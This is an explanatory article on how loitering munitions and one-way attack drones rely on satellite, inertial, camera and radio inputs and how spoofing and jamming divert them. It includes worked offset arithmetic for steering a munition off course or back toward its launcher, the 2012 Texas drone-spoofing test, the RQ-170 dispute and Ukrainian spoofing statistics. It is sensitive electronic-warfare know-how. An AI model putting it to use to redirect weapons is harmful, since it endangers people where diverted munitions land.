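# Spoofing and False Data Against Autonomous Munitions

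## What a loitering munition relies on, and what it means to deceive it

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, can wait over an area, and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The United States and Germany were the first to try the idea, as a cheap way to hunt mobile air-defence systems, but they abandoned it. Israel and Iran carried on and produced the Harpy and the Ababil in the 1980s, as Aviram recounts in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* (2025). Loitering munitions have since been built for targets other than radars. Of the 24 models in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), three attack radars, eight attack armour and thirteen attack people.

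An onboard computer steers each of these weapons using data from the navigation receiver, the sensors and the radio, and if that data is false, the computer will usually act on it. An adversary can exploit this to send the weapon off course, onto the wrong target or back toward the side that launched it. *UAVs* (2026), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), mentions reports from Ukraine of successful spoofing against Russian attack drones and of drones crossing back into Russia. Deception is also one source of what Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), called "known unknowns", failures that are sure to occur but whose form nobody can foresee.

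### Loitering munitions, one-way attack drones and missiles

A one-way attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to a target and explodes there, often at coordinates set before launch. Some can also loiter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the term in this broad sense, which includes loitering munitions.

Others draw a sharper line, but they disagree about whether the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, is a loitering munition. In *Networking the Shahed*, Hinz (2026) argues that it is not, because a loitering munition has a camera, a video link to an operator and a control link back, so that a person can attack a target that has moved. The traditional Shahed has none of these and flies automatically to a preset point. In *Clear Warning*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, James Page calls the Shahed-136 a loitering munition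 throughout and reserves "drone" for aircraft that come home. The dispute may not last, since Hinz also notes that both Iran and Russia have been adding long-distance data links to such aircraft.

Guided missiles overlap with both. NATO's glossary defines a missile as a self-propelled munition whose course is controlled in flight, and Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones* points out that a long-range attack drone fully meets this definition. On that account, such a drone differs from a cruise missile only in degree, being slower and cheaper, with a smaller warhead and simpler guidance. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that advances in guidance, propulsion and payload are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles, which complicates efforts to regulate them.

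A loitering munition has more time to find its target than most missiles do. A homing missile can search only briefly and over a small area. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) explains that a crew can launch a loitering munition without knowing exactly when or where it will strike, and can often call off the attack at a late stage. The extra time also gives an adversary longer to interfere, and for that purpose the inputs the weapon depends on matter much more than what it is called.

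### The inputs, one by one

This section uses an imaginary munition as an example. Its crew launches it at an armoured vehicle 100 km due east, and it flies in a straight line through still air at 50 metres per second (180 km/h). The flight takes 2,000 seconds, or a little over 33 minutes. The munition carries a satellite navigation receiver, inertial sensors, a camera, stored maps and target data, and a radio. Its crew can set it to dive at fixed coordinates or to circle over an area 4 km across and look for the vehicle.

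These figures are made up but typical. Aviram gives cruising speeds of 150 to 600 km/h for loitering munitions as a class, and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes Ukrainian strike drones that have ranges of 30 to 200 km and cost only thousands of dollars each.

**Satellite navigation (GNSS)** uses timed radio signals from satellite systems such as GPS, Galileo or GLONASS. The receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from several satellites, and solves for its own position and the exact time. The great advantage of satellite navigation is that its error does not build up, so a fix in the thirtieth minute is as accurate as one in the first. Aviram divides a flight into midcourse navigation toward the target area and terminal guidance onto the target itself. For many one-way attack drones, satellite navigation does both jobs, so the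 drone flies to a pair of coordinates and hits whatever is there.

**Inertial navigation** estimates position by adding up measured accelerations and turns from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it by radio, but small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, the error in the estimated distance after time *t* is ½*bt*². If *b* is one thousandth of a metre per second squared, the error is 500 metres after 1,000 seconds and 2 km after 2,000 seconds, when the imaginary munition reaches its target. (This calculation leaves out errors in the measured turns, which real systems also have.) Designers therefore usually combine inertial and satellite navigation. The inertial sensors track the motion between satellite fixes, and the fixes keep the inertial error small. An adversary may still be able to deceive the inertial sensors.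 *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes research in which physical interference produced false readings in them.

**A camera or a radar-seeking sensor** can find the target, and a camera can also help with navigation. For navigation, software compares the ground below with stored reference images to work out where the aircraft is. IISS notes that cruise missiles have done this for decades and that cheap aircraft now do it too, although changes in the terrain and very low flight still cause trouble. To find a target with a camera, either an operator watches the video and picks something out, or software searches the picture for a match with a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that stands for a kind of target. A radar-seeking sensor detects radio emissions instead. The Harpy, for instance, flies to a set area and searches for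 radar signals on a list that its users loaded beforehand. Bode and Watts stress that a profile is only a technical approximation of what the user means to strike. To mislead the weapon, an adversary has to match the profile, which can be much easier than producing a real target.

**Stored maps and target data** include the route, the reference images, the target's coordinates or profile, the limits of the search area and any trained recognition model. The weapon uses them to interpret its other inputs. A receiver can establish the aircraft's latitude and longitude, but only the stored file identifies that position as the destination. If someone has entered the wrong coordinates, the weapon will hit the wrong place even if every sensor works perfectly.

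**The radio link** carries video and status reports to the operator and commands back to the aircraft. The operator can use it to choose or change a target, or to abort. Not every weapon has one. According to Aviram, camera-guided munitions need a link because a person must take part until the seeker has locked on, but munitions that home on radars or fly to satellite coordinates don't need one. Direct contact with a ground station reaches about 200 km at most. IISS reports that both sides in Ukraine have extended this range with airborne relays and have begun to fit satellite internet terminals to some aircraft.

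### Autonomy is a matter of functions

Asking which of a weapon's functions run without a person is more useful than asking whether the weapon is autonomous. Bode and Watts, drawing on earlier SIPRI research, list five functions that could: mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability with other systems, and monitoring of the machine's own condition. Their study concentrates on mobility and targeting, which also matter most for deception.

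The degree of human control over targeting varies. A person "in the loop" deliberates over the target or picks it from a list the system has drawn up. A person "on the loop" approves a target the system has selected, or has a limited time to veto it. "Out of the loop" means the software selects and strikes targets by itself, based on a preset profile. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having a person in the loop, but Bode and Watts could not establish from public sources how crews actually use them.

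A weapon can navigate autonomously without choosing its own target. When a drone flies to fixed coordinates, a person has chosen the target before launch, but the drone flies itself the whole way, so a false position can take it somewhere else. Deception is therefore a problem for even the simplest weapons in the class, as well as for those that select their own targets.

Automating a function also changes which inputs are worth attacking. The Ukrainian drones that RSIS describes home in on their targets semi-autonomously. They are much harder to stop by jamming because they depend less on radio signals in the last part of the flight, but they depend more on a camera and a recognition model.

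### Denying data and falsifying it

*Jamming* drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver gets no usable data, while *spoofing* sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as true. OPS Group (2026), a network of people in flight operations, describes satellite navigation spoofing as counterfeit signals overpowering the real ones, so that the receiver passes on a false position, time or altitude. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, warns airlines that spoofing poses a greater risk than jamming because it may take longer to detect, whereas jamming is typically obvious to a crew at once. A munition has no crew on board to notice a false signal.

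An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a trained model misclassify it. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes such inputs as a new way to disturb the behaviour of autonomous weapons, which few people had taken seriously until recently. *Data poisoning* corrupts the data from which a model learns, before anyone uses the model. *Hacking* is unauthorised access to a computer or network, whatever the intruder does next. *False data injection* is the general term for putting false data into a system's sensors, links, software or training set.

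We can organize this list by whether the adversary denies data or falsifies it, and by whether this happens before or during the weapon's use.

| | Data denied | Data falsified |
|---|---|---|
| **During use** | Jamming of satellite signals or of the radio link | Spoofing, adversarial examples, decoys, false commands |
| **Beforehand** | Deletion of maps, target files or training images | Data poisoning, altered maps, coordinates or target profiles |

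The scheme is a simplified version of the one in NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST separates attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model in service, then sorts them by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. The two schemes classify some attacks differently. NIST counts false training records that merely ruin a model as an attack on availability, while the table lists them under falsified data. A backdoor attack belongs in more than one row of the table because the attacker plants a hidden pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model.

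Other authors classify attacks differently. *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an introduction written for UNIDIR (Kostopoulos, 2019), divides attacks on data into poisoning, denial and espionage. Its examples of poisoning include a well-known experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a vision model no longer recognised it. Under NIST's definitions, this is an adversarial example, because the model had finished learning and only the sign had changed. NIST's usage is better for weapons because it shows where a remedy could work. Checking the training data would not have stopped the stickers from fooling the model.

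The line between spoofing and hacking is less clear. Aerospace Innovations reports a specialist's warning that an attacker who has broken into a navigation device can alter its output without transmitting any false signal. The weapon would go astray just as it would under spoofing, but a search for suspicious radio signals would find nothing. According to RNT Foundation's *PNT cyber guidance update* (2026), the US government is still debating whether interference with navigation is a cyberattack, electronic warfare or something else, and the answer affects who handles it and which budget pays for it.

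### Four hard cases

An inflatable tank does not interfere with the camera, which accurately records a real object. The error is in identifying that object as a tank. By the two questions, this still counts as falsified during use, but the right word is decoy. It is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, since a person watching the video might well make the same mistake. Decoys should not be dismissed for being low-tech. RAND, the US research organisation, studied adversarial attacks meant to hide objects from military systems and judged them less dangerous than the academic literature implies. Such attacks are hard to design and carry out, and simpler tricks are often cheaper and work better. This finding applies to inflatable tanks only by analogy, since they present a false object rather than hide a real one, but the cost argument looks much the same.

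A false radar emitter deceives a radar-seeking munition much as the inflatable tank deceives a camera. It counts as spoofing because it transmits a signal that the receiver accepts as coming from an air-defence radar. The definition of spoofing is not limited to satellite navigation, although many people use the word only in that sense.

Kostopoulos would call stealing a password espionage. The theft neither denies nor falsifies data, so the table doesn't cover it. The table applies only once the thief uses the password to change a target file before launch, send a false command in flight, or lock out the rightful operator, which would be denial. A false command sent this way is hard to detect because the message is correct in form and only the sender is wrong.

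The last case is a drone that loses satellite navigation to jamming, flies on with its inertial sensors and drifts across a border as their error grows. The adversary denied it data but fed it nothing false, so it is not a *redirected weapon*, meaning one that keeps flying under its own guidance but goes somewhere its user did not intend because of false input. People on the ground where it comes down would see no difference, and investigators may struggle to find one. EASA reports that some side effects of jamming look like spoofing, and vice versa, even in airliners, where a crew can describe what happened.

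## How a false position changes where a weapon flies

Jamming and spoofing can both bring a drone down in the wrong place. According to Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, jamming increases random error in the drone's navigation, while spoofing introduces a systematic bias. A bias is more useful to an adversary because it pushes the aircraft in a consistent direction.

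### From travel times to a position

A navigation receiver turns signal travel times into distances and reads each satellite's position from orbit data in the signal. The satellites are about 20,000 km up and radio waves travel at roughly 300,000 km per second, so a signal from directly overhead takes about 0.067 seconds to arrive.

A timing error of one millionth of a second makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 300 metres. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but a drone's receiver has only a cheap clock, so it has to solve for its own clock error as well as its three position coordinates. With four unknowns, it needs signals from at least four satellites.

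A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the imaginary munition from the previous section navigates by two radio beacons, one at its launch site and the other 200 km to the east. After flying 60 km east, it is 60 km from the western beacon and 140 km from the eastern one. A clock error changes both measured distances by the same amount, so their difference is still correct. The munition can therefore compute its position from the western distance *w* and the eastern distance *e* as (200 + *w* − *e*) / 2, which gives (200 + 60 − 140) / 2 = 60 km.

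Now suppose false signals make the western beacon appear 130 km away and the eastern one 70 km away. The same formula gives 130 km. The arithmetic is correct regardless of who sent the signals.

If the false signals had added the same delay to both distances, the computed position would have stayed at 60 km and only the clock would have been wrong. To produce a particular false position, an adversary has to get the signals' timing right relative to one another. Steering a drone this way is much harder than confusing it, and a lot of real spoofing is cruder. In RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*, the analyst Thomas Withington describes much of it as a fake signal with incorrect timing, which confuses the drones.

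### Why receivers accept signals from anyone

GPS has one class of signal for the US military and another for everybody. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2012 that a group of mostly Air Force officers designed the system over a single weekend in 1973. He said the military signal was later encrypted to prevent imitation, while the civil signal stayed open and its detailed specifications were released to encourage people to use it.

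Anyone could therefore build a receiver or learn the signal format well enough to copy it. Humphreys compared civil GPS to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against forgery. The designers did not foresee how much would depend on it. Until 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the civil signal. When it stopped, position errors shrank from the size of a football field to the size of a small room, and engineers began to put civil GPS into cars, phones, power grids and banking systems.

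The drone industry's trade association pointed out at the same hearing that researchers had written about spoofing since the 1990s and that the US Department of Transportation had studied it in 2001. But Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) reported in *Drone Hack* that proposals to counter it by adding a cryptographic signature to the civil signal had made no progress because they had no dedicated funding.

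The satellite signals are also weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise by the time they reach the ground, as Zeng and colleagues explain. A much closer transmitter can therefore easily overpower them. If the false signals have the right format, the receiver can hardly tell them from real ones and may start to follow them. The attacker can then control the position the receiver computes by adjusting the timing of the false signals.

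Humphreys showed the subcommittee an animation of how a false position affects an aircraft. A "ghost" aircraft separates from the real one and marks the position the receiver calculates. The autopilot then lines up the ghost with the destination, while the real aircraft flies somewhere else.

### The arithmetic of an offset

The distance between the ghost and the real aircraft is the offset, *b*. (In the previous section the same letter stood for an accelerometer error.) In the simplest case the offset is constant, so that

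reported position = true position + *b*.

The autopilot flies until the reported position equals the target, *T*. At that moment the true position is *T* − *b*, and the weapon dives there.

The imaginary munition starts at 0 km and has a target at 100 km. When it is actually at 60 km, a false signal adds 70 km to its position, so the receiver reports 130 km. The computer calculates that the munition has overshot by 30 km and flies it 30 km back west. The receiver then reports 100 km, the position of the target, but the munition is actually at 30 km. It comes down there, nearer to its launcher but still 30 km away.

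The table gives the result for other offsets, each applied when the munition is truly at 60 km.

| Offset *b* | Reported position | What the munition does | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 60 km | Flies on | 100 km, the target |
| +1 km | 61 km | Flies on and dives early | 99 km |
| −20 km | 40 km | Flies on past the target | 120 km |
| +40 km | 100 km | Dives at once | 60 km |
| +70 km | 130 km | Turns round | 30 km |
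| +100 km | 160 km | Turns round | 0 km, the launcher |

A weapon that computes that it has gone too far still steers toward its target's coordinates. It has no instruction to return to its launcher, and it reaches the launcher only if the offset equals the whole distance from launcher to target.

### A miss, a turn back and a chosen point

An adversary can make a munition miss without knowing where it is or where it is going. If the warhead has to land within 10 metres of the vehicle, any steady offset of more than 10 metres, in any direction, will spoil the attack.

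Turning the munition round takes a larger offset, which has to exceed the distance still to fly (40 km in the example) and point roughly toward the target. An adversary who doesn't know the exact distance can guess high. Late in the flight, the required offset is much smaller, but so is the effect. At 95 km from the launcher, an offset of 10 km is enough to turn the munition round, and it then comes down at 90 km. Bringing it down within 10 km of the launcher takes an offset of at least 90 km, however late the deception begins.

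Hitting a chosen point is harder still. To bring the munition down at a point *P*, the offset must equal *T* − *P*, but *T* is known only to the crew and stored only in the munition's files. Any error in the adversary's estimate of *T* moves the impact point by the same distance. If an adversary wants to hit the launcher but thinks the target is 90 km away when it is 100 km away, they will choose an offset of 90 km, and the munition will land 10 km from the launcher. In two dimensions the offset has a direction as well as a length, so the adversary must get both right and hold them steady until the dive.

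In reports of spoofed weapons, a crash in a field is weak evidence that anyone was steering the drone. Even a drone that comes down on its own side's territory may only have received a large position offset in an unlucky direction.

### Why real flights depart from the sum

The calculation assumes that the munition has no other estimate of its position. Most munitions have inertial sensors, which would give a different position. With the accelerometer error used earlier, the inertial estimate is off by 720 metres after the 1,200 seconds it takes to fly 60 km. A sudden jump of 70 km is almost a hundred times larger than that error, so a computer that compares the two estimates should reject the satellite position.

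Comparison with the inertial sensors helps much less against small offsets. A false position 500 metres from the true one is within the inertial error, but it is enough to make the weapon miss a vehicle. Inertial sensors therefore protect better against the weapon being turned back than against it missing its target.

Offsets are also rarely constant. Suppose the offset starts at zero and grows by 10 metres every second. The munition flies at 50 metres per second, so it appears to fly at 60. It covers the last 40 km of reported distance in 667 seconds, dives, and lands 6.7 km short of the target. It never turns back, because it dives when its reported position reaches the target at 100 km. In this one-dimensional example, only an abrupt jump in the reported position would make it turn back, and inertial sensors reveal abrupt jumps most clearly.

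A circling munition doesn't dive when it reaches its coordinates. It keeps its reported position over the search area, so as the offset grows, the real circle moves in the opposite direction. If the offset grows by 5 metres per second, the centre of the 4 km-wide search area moves 2 km in 400 seconds. A vehicle that was in the middle is then at the edge, and the munition is looking for matches to its target profile over ground that nobody selected.

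Some false signals give every receiver the same fixed location. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that used records of 96 real drone flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing. The attacks supplied either a single false location or coordinates that changed over time. The researchers looked for signs of a false position in how the aircraft moved, without using satellite data.

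A false signal that reports a fixed location, rather than a fixed offset, lets the adversary choose the direction the munition flies but not where it comes down. If the receiver always reports 130 km, the munition turns west and keeps flying west, because the reported position never gets any closer to 100 km. It passes the 30 km mark without diving, and would fly over its own launcher if its fuel lasted and the false signal reached that far. A fixed location of 40 km would send it east, past the target, in the same way.

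The signal's reach also matters, because hills and the curve of the Earth limit the range of a transmitter on the ground. To bring the munition from 60 km back to 30 km, the false signal has to cover that whole stretch for the 600 seconds the flight takes. If the coverage ends at 50 km, the munition flies west out of it, picks up the real satellites, correctly computes that it is 50 km short of the target, and turns east again. In the idealised case, it shuttles back and forth across the edge until it runs out of fuel. A real receiver might be slow to recover the true signals, or might never recover them.

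Fuel also limits how far a deceived munition can fly. If it carries enough for 110 km, it can fly out to 60 km and back to 30 km, a total of 90 km. It cannot return to the launcher, because that takes 120 km, and it would come down 10 km short. Weapons built to loiter have more fuel to spare. Half an hour of loitering at 50 metres per second is another 90 km of flight, which can take a deceived munition a long way in the wrong direction.

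All of this applies to weapons that steer by satellite navigation for the whole flight. If a munition uses a camera for the last part, a modest offset may still leave the real target in view, and the camera can correct the error. If the offset is larger, the munition starts searching for the target in the wrong place.

### The Texas experiments

On 19 June 2012, Humphreys and his students used false GPS signals to take control of a flying drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called it the first known unequivocal demonstration that this was feasible. The Department of Homeland Security had offered civilian researchers the use of the range. *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), from the university's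 wireless research group, WNCG, reports that the department agreed to the test on condition that the team bring all its own equipment, including the drone.

The aircraft was an $80,000 helicopter of a type used by police, about a metre and a half long and weighing 4.5 kg. The team left it in its factory configuration. Its computer used a Kalman filter to combine data from a civil GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The filter keeps a running estimate of position and weights each new measurement by its expected error. A ground controller ordered the helicopter to hover at about 18 metres. The team then transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

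The false signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, so its autopilot made it descend toward the desert floor until a safety pilot took manual control. The same offset arithmetic applies to height. The autopilot was holding the reported height steady, so the true height fell as the offset grew.

False GPS data misled the helicopter about its height even though it had an altimeter. Shepard and colleagues explain that its navigation filter ignored the height given by GPS and relied on the altimeter for direct measurements, but used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. The false speed was enough to pull the estimate away from the true height, which shows that an independent sensor gives little protection if the software lets a false reading outweigh it.

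Shepard and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only short-term control in three dimensions, over a drone hovering nearby. They wrote that making a drone crash was easy but fine control was not. Once the false signals stopped the autopilot from tracking the drone's real motion, the person sending them had to do the autopilot's job, which required knowing the drone's true position to within metres, in real time. A full system would also have to model how the autopilot reacts and estimate the path it was trying to follow. Hitting a chosen point requires the same things, according to the arithmetic.

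Michael Toscano, who headed the trade association, stressed the limits of the demonstration in a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives. He said the team had needed four years to write its software and had attacked a drone with few safeguards that was hovering close to the ground. Real conditions would be much harder, he argued, because an attacker would have to find and track the target as well as overpower the signals. His argument is fair about steering a drone but weaker about making one crash or miss, since Shepard and colleagues judged that much less sophisticated signals would be enough to disrupt a commercial drone's navigation.

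Kerns, Shepard and colleagues gave a fuller scientific account two years later in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They defined a drone as captured when the spoofer gains the ability to eventually specify the drone's estimates of its position and velocity, and they treated controlling it after capture as a separate problem. From analysis and simulation of how a captured drone and spoofer interact, they concluded that the drone could potentially fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm, though the field test showed only "rudimentary control".

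Published accounts differ on how the test ended. Kerns and colleagues write that navigation errors caused the drone to crash, whereas WNCG reported in 2012 that the safety pilot saved it just before impact. In both accounts, the drone did not recover by itself. A munition has no safety pilot to intervene, but it also doesn't usually hover 18 metres above the ground. The university planned to repeat the test the following year from 10 km away on a moving drone, which would have been much closer to the military case.

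### The dispute over the RQ-170

An incident in Iran six months earlier had drawn the Texas team to drones. In December 2011, Iranian television showed a nearly intact RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying from Afghanistan. The United States confirmed that Iran had the aircraft, but the two governments have never agreed on how it came down.

Iranian accounts varied from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011) noted that some early reports from Iran suggested the drone had been shot down, while the semi-official Fars agency quoted a military official who said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it. The most detailed version came from an anonymous engineer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said Iranian specialists cut the drone's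 radio link with noise, which put it on autopilot, and then falsified its GPS position so that it landed near Kashmar, 225 km inside Iran, as if it were landing at its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the two places differed in altitude by a few metres, which damaged the drone's underside.

If this is true, it is an extreme case of hitting a chosen point. The base was across the border, so the offset must have been at least 225 km. The engineer claimed that the Iranians had simplified the job by picking a landing place that had the same altitude as the base and shared one of its two map coordinates, so they had to falsify only the other coordinate. But they would still have had to hold the offset steady throughout the approach, until touchdown.

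American specialists were mostly sceptical. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Iran would have had to detect a stealth aircraft, jam its encrypted navigation signal and substitute a false one that the drone would obey. Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that Iranian air defences could even detect the aircraft. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, thought that a country with such an ability would keep quiet about it. One specialist conceded that Iran might have succeeded with Russian or Chinese help.

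The strongest technical objection is that the RQ-170 should have been using the encrypted military signal, whereas the Texas team had imitated an open civil one. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" for this reason, but they mentioned a conjecture that could make the claims plausible. The drone might have been programmed to fall back on civil signals when it lost the military ones, though nobody has shown publicly that it was. Some American engineers also maintained that the drone navigated mainly by its inertial sensors, in which case a false satellite position would have affected it less.

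The US account is also incomplete. An unnamed official told AP that the drone had malfunctioned and that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it", but gave no details. American officials could not explain at the time how the aircraft survived in such good condition. The Washington Free Beacon, a news site, later cited an official who pointed to US reports attributing the loss to GPS spoofing. By July 2012, according to WNCG, neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had given an explanation.

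Both sides had an interest in their own account, and both relied largely on anonymous sources. The physical evidence fits either account, because the damaged underside could equally have come from a rough glide after a malfunction or from a landing at slightly the wrong height. A malfunction requires fewer unlikely steps. Iran may also have jammed the radio link before the drone came down for some other reason, which would make part of the engineer's story true.

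The technical literature nevertheless reports the incident as an established success. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) states in a footnote that Iran deceived the drone with spoofed signals and let it land on Iranian territory, citing a website's list of top spoofing events. The claim is still unproven, so it is poor evidence that anyone can land a military aircraft where they choose.

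### What has changed since 2012

Spoofing once took a university team four years of work, but Zeng and colleagues report that cheap, programmable radios can now severely disrupt the commercial receivers that many drones carry. Drone defenses have not kept up, partly because the best protection needs large antennas and heavy computation, and a small aircraft has little room for either. These limits apply especially to a cheap munition that will fly only once.

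Steering has not become easier to the same degree. Cheaper transmitters don't help an adversary learn where a weapon is aimed, and an adversary who doesn't know this can only guess the offset needed to send it to a chosen point. Reports from the war in Ukraine now include claims of steering as well as disruption. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of directing Ukrainian drones into the territory of NATO members. Sending a drone across a border takes far less precision than hitting a building on the other side.

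## Weapons sent astray or back in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine openly uses spoofing against Russian attack drones, and since 2024 many of these drones have crossed into Belarus or turned back toward Russia. In 2026 Ukrainian drones began coming down in the Baltic states and Finland, where officials suspected Russian interference. Most figures on these incidents come from the Ukrainian Air Force, a company that makes spoofing equipment, or governments that have taken a side in the war. An independent group in Belarus has also counted drones, which allows a partial check on these figures.

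### Pokrova

Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, first named the Pokrova system publicly in an essay for The Economist in November 2023. He described it as a nationwide system that could suppress satellite navigation signals or replace them with false ones. On 13 February 2024 an Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, confirmed that Ukraine was using Pokrova alongside other electronic systems. The Kyiv Post reported that almost everything else about it was secret, including whether it sits on vehicles or at fixed sites.

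Some signs suggested that Ukraine's spoofing worked. At the end of January 2024, people began to find Shaheds on the ground with no visible damage. On 3 February, the Ukrainian Air Force counted 11 drones destroyed and another 7 that had missed their targets and disappeared. Kyiv Post had earlier put the normal failure rate at about 4%, based on data from the Russian side. At that rate, fewer than one of these 18 drones, on average, would have failed without Ukrainian interference.

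Seven failures are too many to blame on faults alone, although one night is a small sample. An undamaged drone shows only that no missile or bullet hit it. Jamming could have had the same result as spoofing, since a drone with no usable satellite position can drift until its fuel runs out.

### What "lost" proves

The Air Force's nightly reports list drones as "lost" if air defences did not shoot them down and they did not reach their targets. The table gives the Air Force's figures for four attacks in autumn 2024.

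| Attack | Drones counted | Shot down | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| 10 November | 145 | 62 | 67 | 46% |
| 26 November | 188 | 76 | 95 | 51% |
| 1–2 December | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |

Vakulina's *Lost and spoofed*, a Euronews article, reported that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, attributed the increase to better Ukrainian electronic warfare. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Sends Shahed Drones Back to Russia and Belarus Using Spoofing Technology* went further, stating that spoofing had diverted all 95 of the drones missing on 26 November. It summarised a Le Monde report in which a source close to Ukrainian military intelligence said spoofing was sending Shaheds into Russia and Belarus.

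The Air Force's own figures support much less than that, and suggest that most of the missing drones never left Ukraine. The Air Force reported that only five of the 188 drones had flown toward Belarus, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Media find out why Russian UAVs end up in Belarus*. Online.UA's *"Shaheds" flew to Belarus and Moldova after the Russian attack on Ukraine* (2024) reported on 10 November that 67 drones were lost inside Ukraine and 10 left its airspace for Moldova, Belarus or Russia.

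Faults explain few of these losses, since a 4% failure rate would account for only four or five drones in an attack of 110. Decoys are a bigger complication. The Associated Press' November 2024 investigation, *Operation False Target*, found that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending. Some carried rags or foam in place of a warhead, and they looked the same as armed drones on radar. Decoys are meant to waste defenders' missiles and time, so one that crashes in a field after doing so has not failed.

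Suppose that 55 of the 110 drones launched on 1–2 December were decoys. Ukrainian crews could not tell decoys from the other drones, so about 26 of the 52 they shot down would have been decoys. If the remaining 29 decoys all simply ran out of fuel, they would account for more than half of the 50 drones lost. About 21 losses would remain to be explained, or perhaps 17 after allowing for faults. Russia had begun producing decoys only that year, so a growing share of decoys could explain part of the rise from 22% to 45%.

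Electronic warfare probably caused many of the other losses, but the count does not distinguish spoofing from jamming. Ukraine was spoofing at the time. In Ukrinform's *General Staff explains GPS confusion in Ukraine*, the military acknowledged using false GPS signals during air attacks and warned that they could disrupt people's phones. Spoofing therefore probably caused some of the losses, but this evidence does not show how many.

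### Why so many reached Belarus

The Belarusian Hajun project, an independent group that monitors military activity in Belarus, provides a better test because it tracks where the drones went. It told Euronews that regular flights into Belarus began on 11 July 2024. It counted 9 drones that month, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November, of which 148 were Shaheds. At least 38 arrived on 24–25 November, a record at the time.

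Russia was also launching more drones, but not enough to explain the increase in arrivals in Belarus. The Associated Press counted at least 1,889 launches in October, and President Zelenskyy put the November total at more than 2,500. Launches rose by about a third, while arrivals tripled. The 151 arrivals in November still equalled only about 6% of the drones launched.

Komersant Ukrainian's *In November, 151 Russian drones flew into Belarus* (2024) reports Hajun's finding that 82 of the 151 drones flew on to Ukraine or Russia and 66 vanished from radar. Belarusian air defences shot down at least three. On the night of 1–2 December, one drone flew toward Belarus, turned off to Russia, came back to Belarus and then left for Russia again. Its path resembles that of the idealised drone in the previous section, which shuttles in and out of a false signal, although a faulty drone might also wander.

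Hajun counted 31 drone entries into Belarus that night. The Air Force's figures leave only 8 drones that were neither shot down nor listed as lost. If the 31 entries were separate drones, at least 23 of them must have been either among the 50 listed as lost or shot down after flying back to Ukraine. A good part of the drones listed as lost that night may therefore have been in Belarus.

John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Euronews that the drones went to Belarus rather than back to where they started because spoofing pushes a drone off course gradually instead of reversing it. This agrees with the offset arithmetic, in which a slowly growing error is harder to detect with inertial sensors than a sudden jump. Drones launched from Russia's Bryansk, Oryol and Kursk regions toward Kyiv fly roughly south-west, with Belarus on their right. A sideways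 error of some tens of kilometres can take them over the border, whereas returning them to the launch site would take an offset as long as the whole flight.

Two details fit this explanation less well. Ukrainians posted screenshots that autumn of phones showing false positions in Russia and Belarus. A drone whose receiver always reported a place in Belarus would fly south toward its target in Ukraine, away from Belarus. The drones may therefore have received different signals from the phones, or the false positions may have changed over time. NV's *Russian drones flood Belarusian airspace during overnight attack on Ukraine* (2024) also reports that three of at least 21 drones that entered Belarus on 3 December came directly from Russia. Ukrainian signals may have reached these three near the border, but the drones might equally have been faulty or on a planned route.

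The ISW argued that Russia had not planned the flights, since Belarus scrambled jets in November and seemed unprepared. But Hajun said Belarus sent up aircraft only on some occasions, and NV reported that it sent none on 3 December. The Belarusian air force's reaction is therefore weak evidence of what Russia expected.

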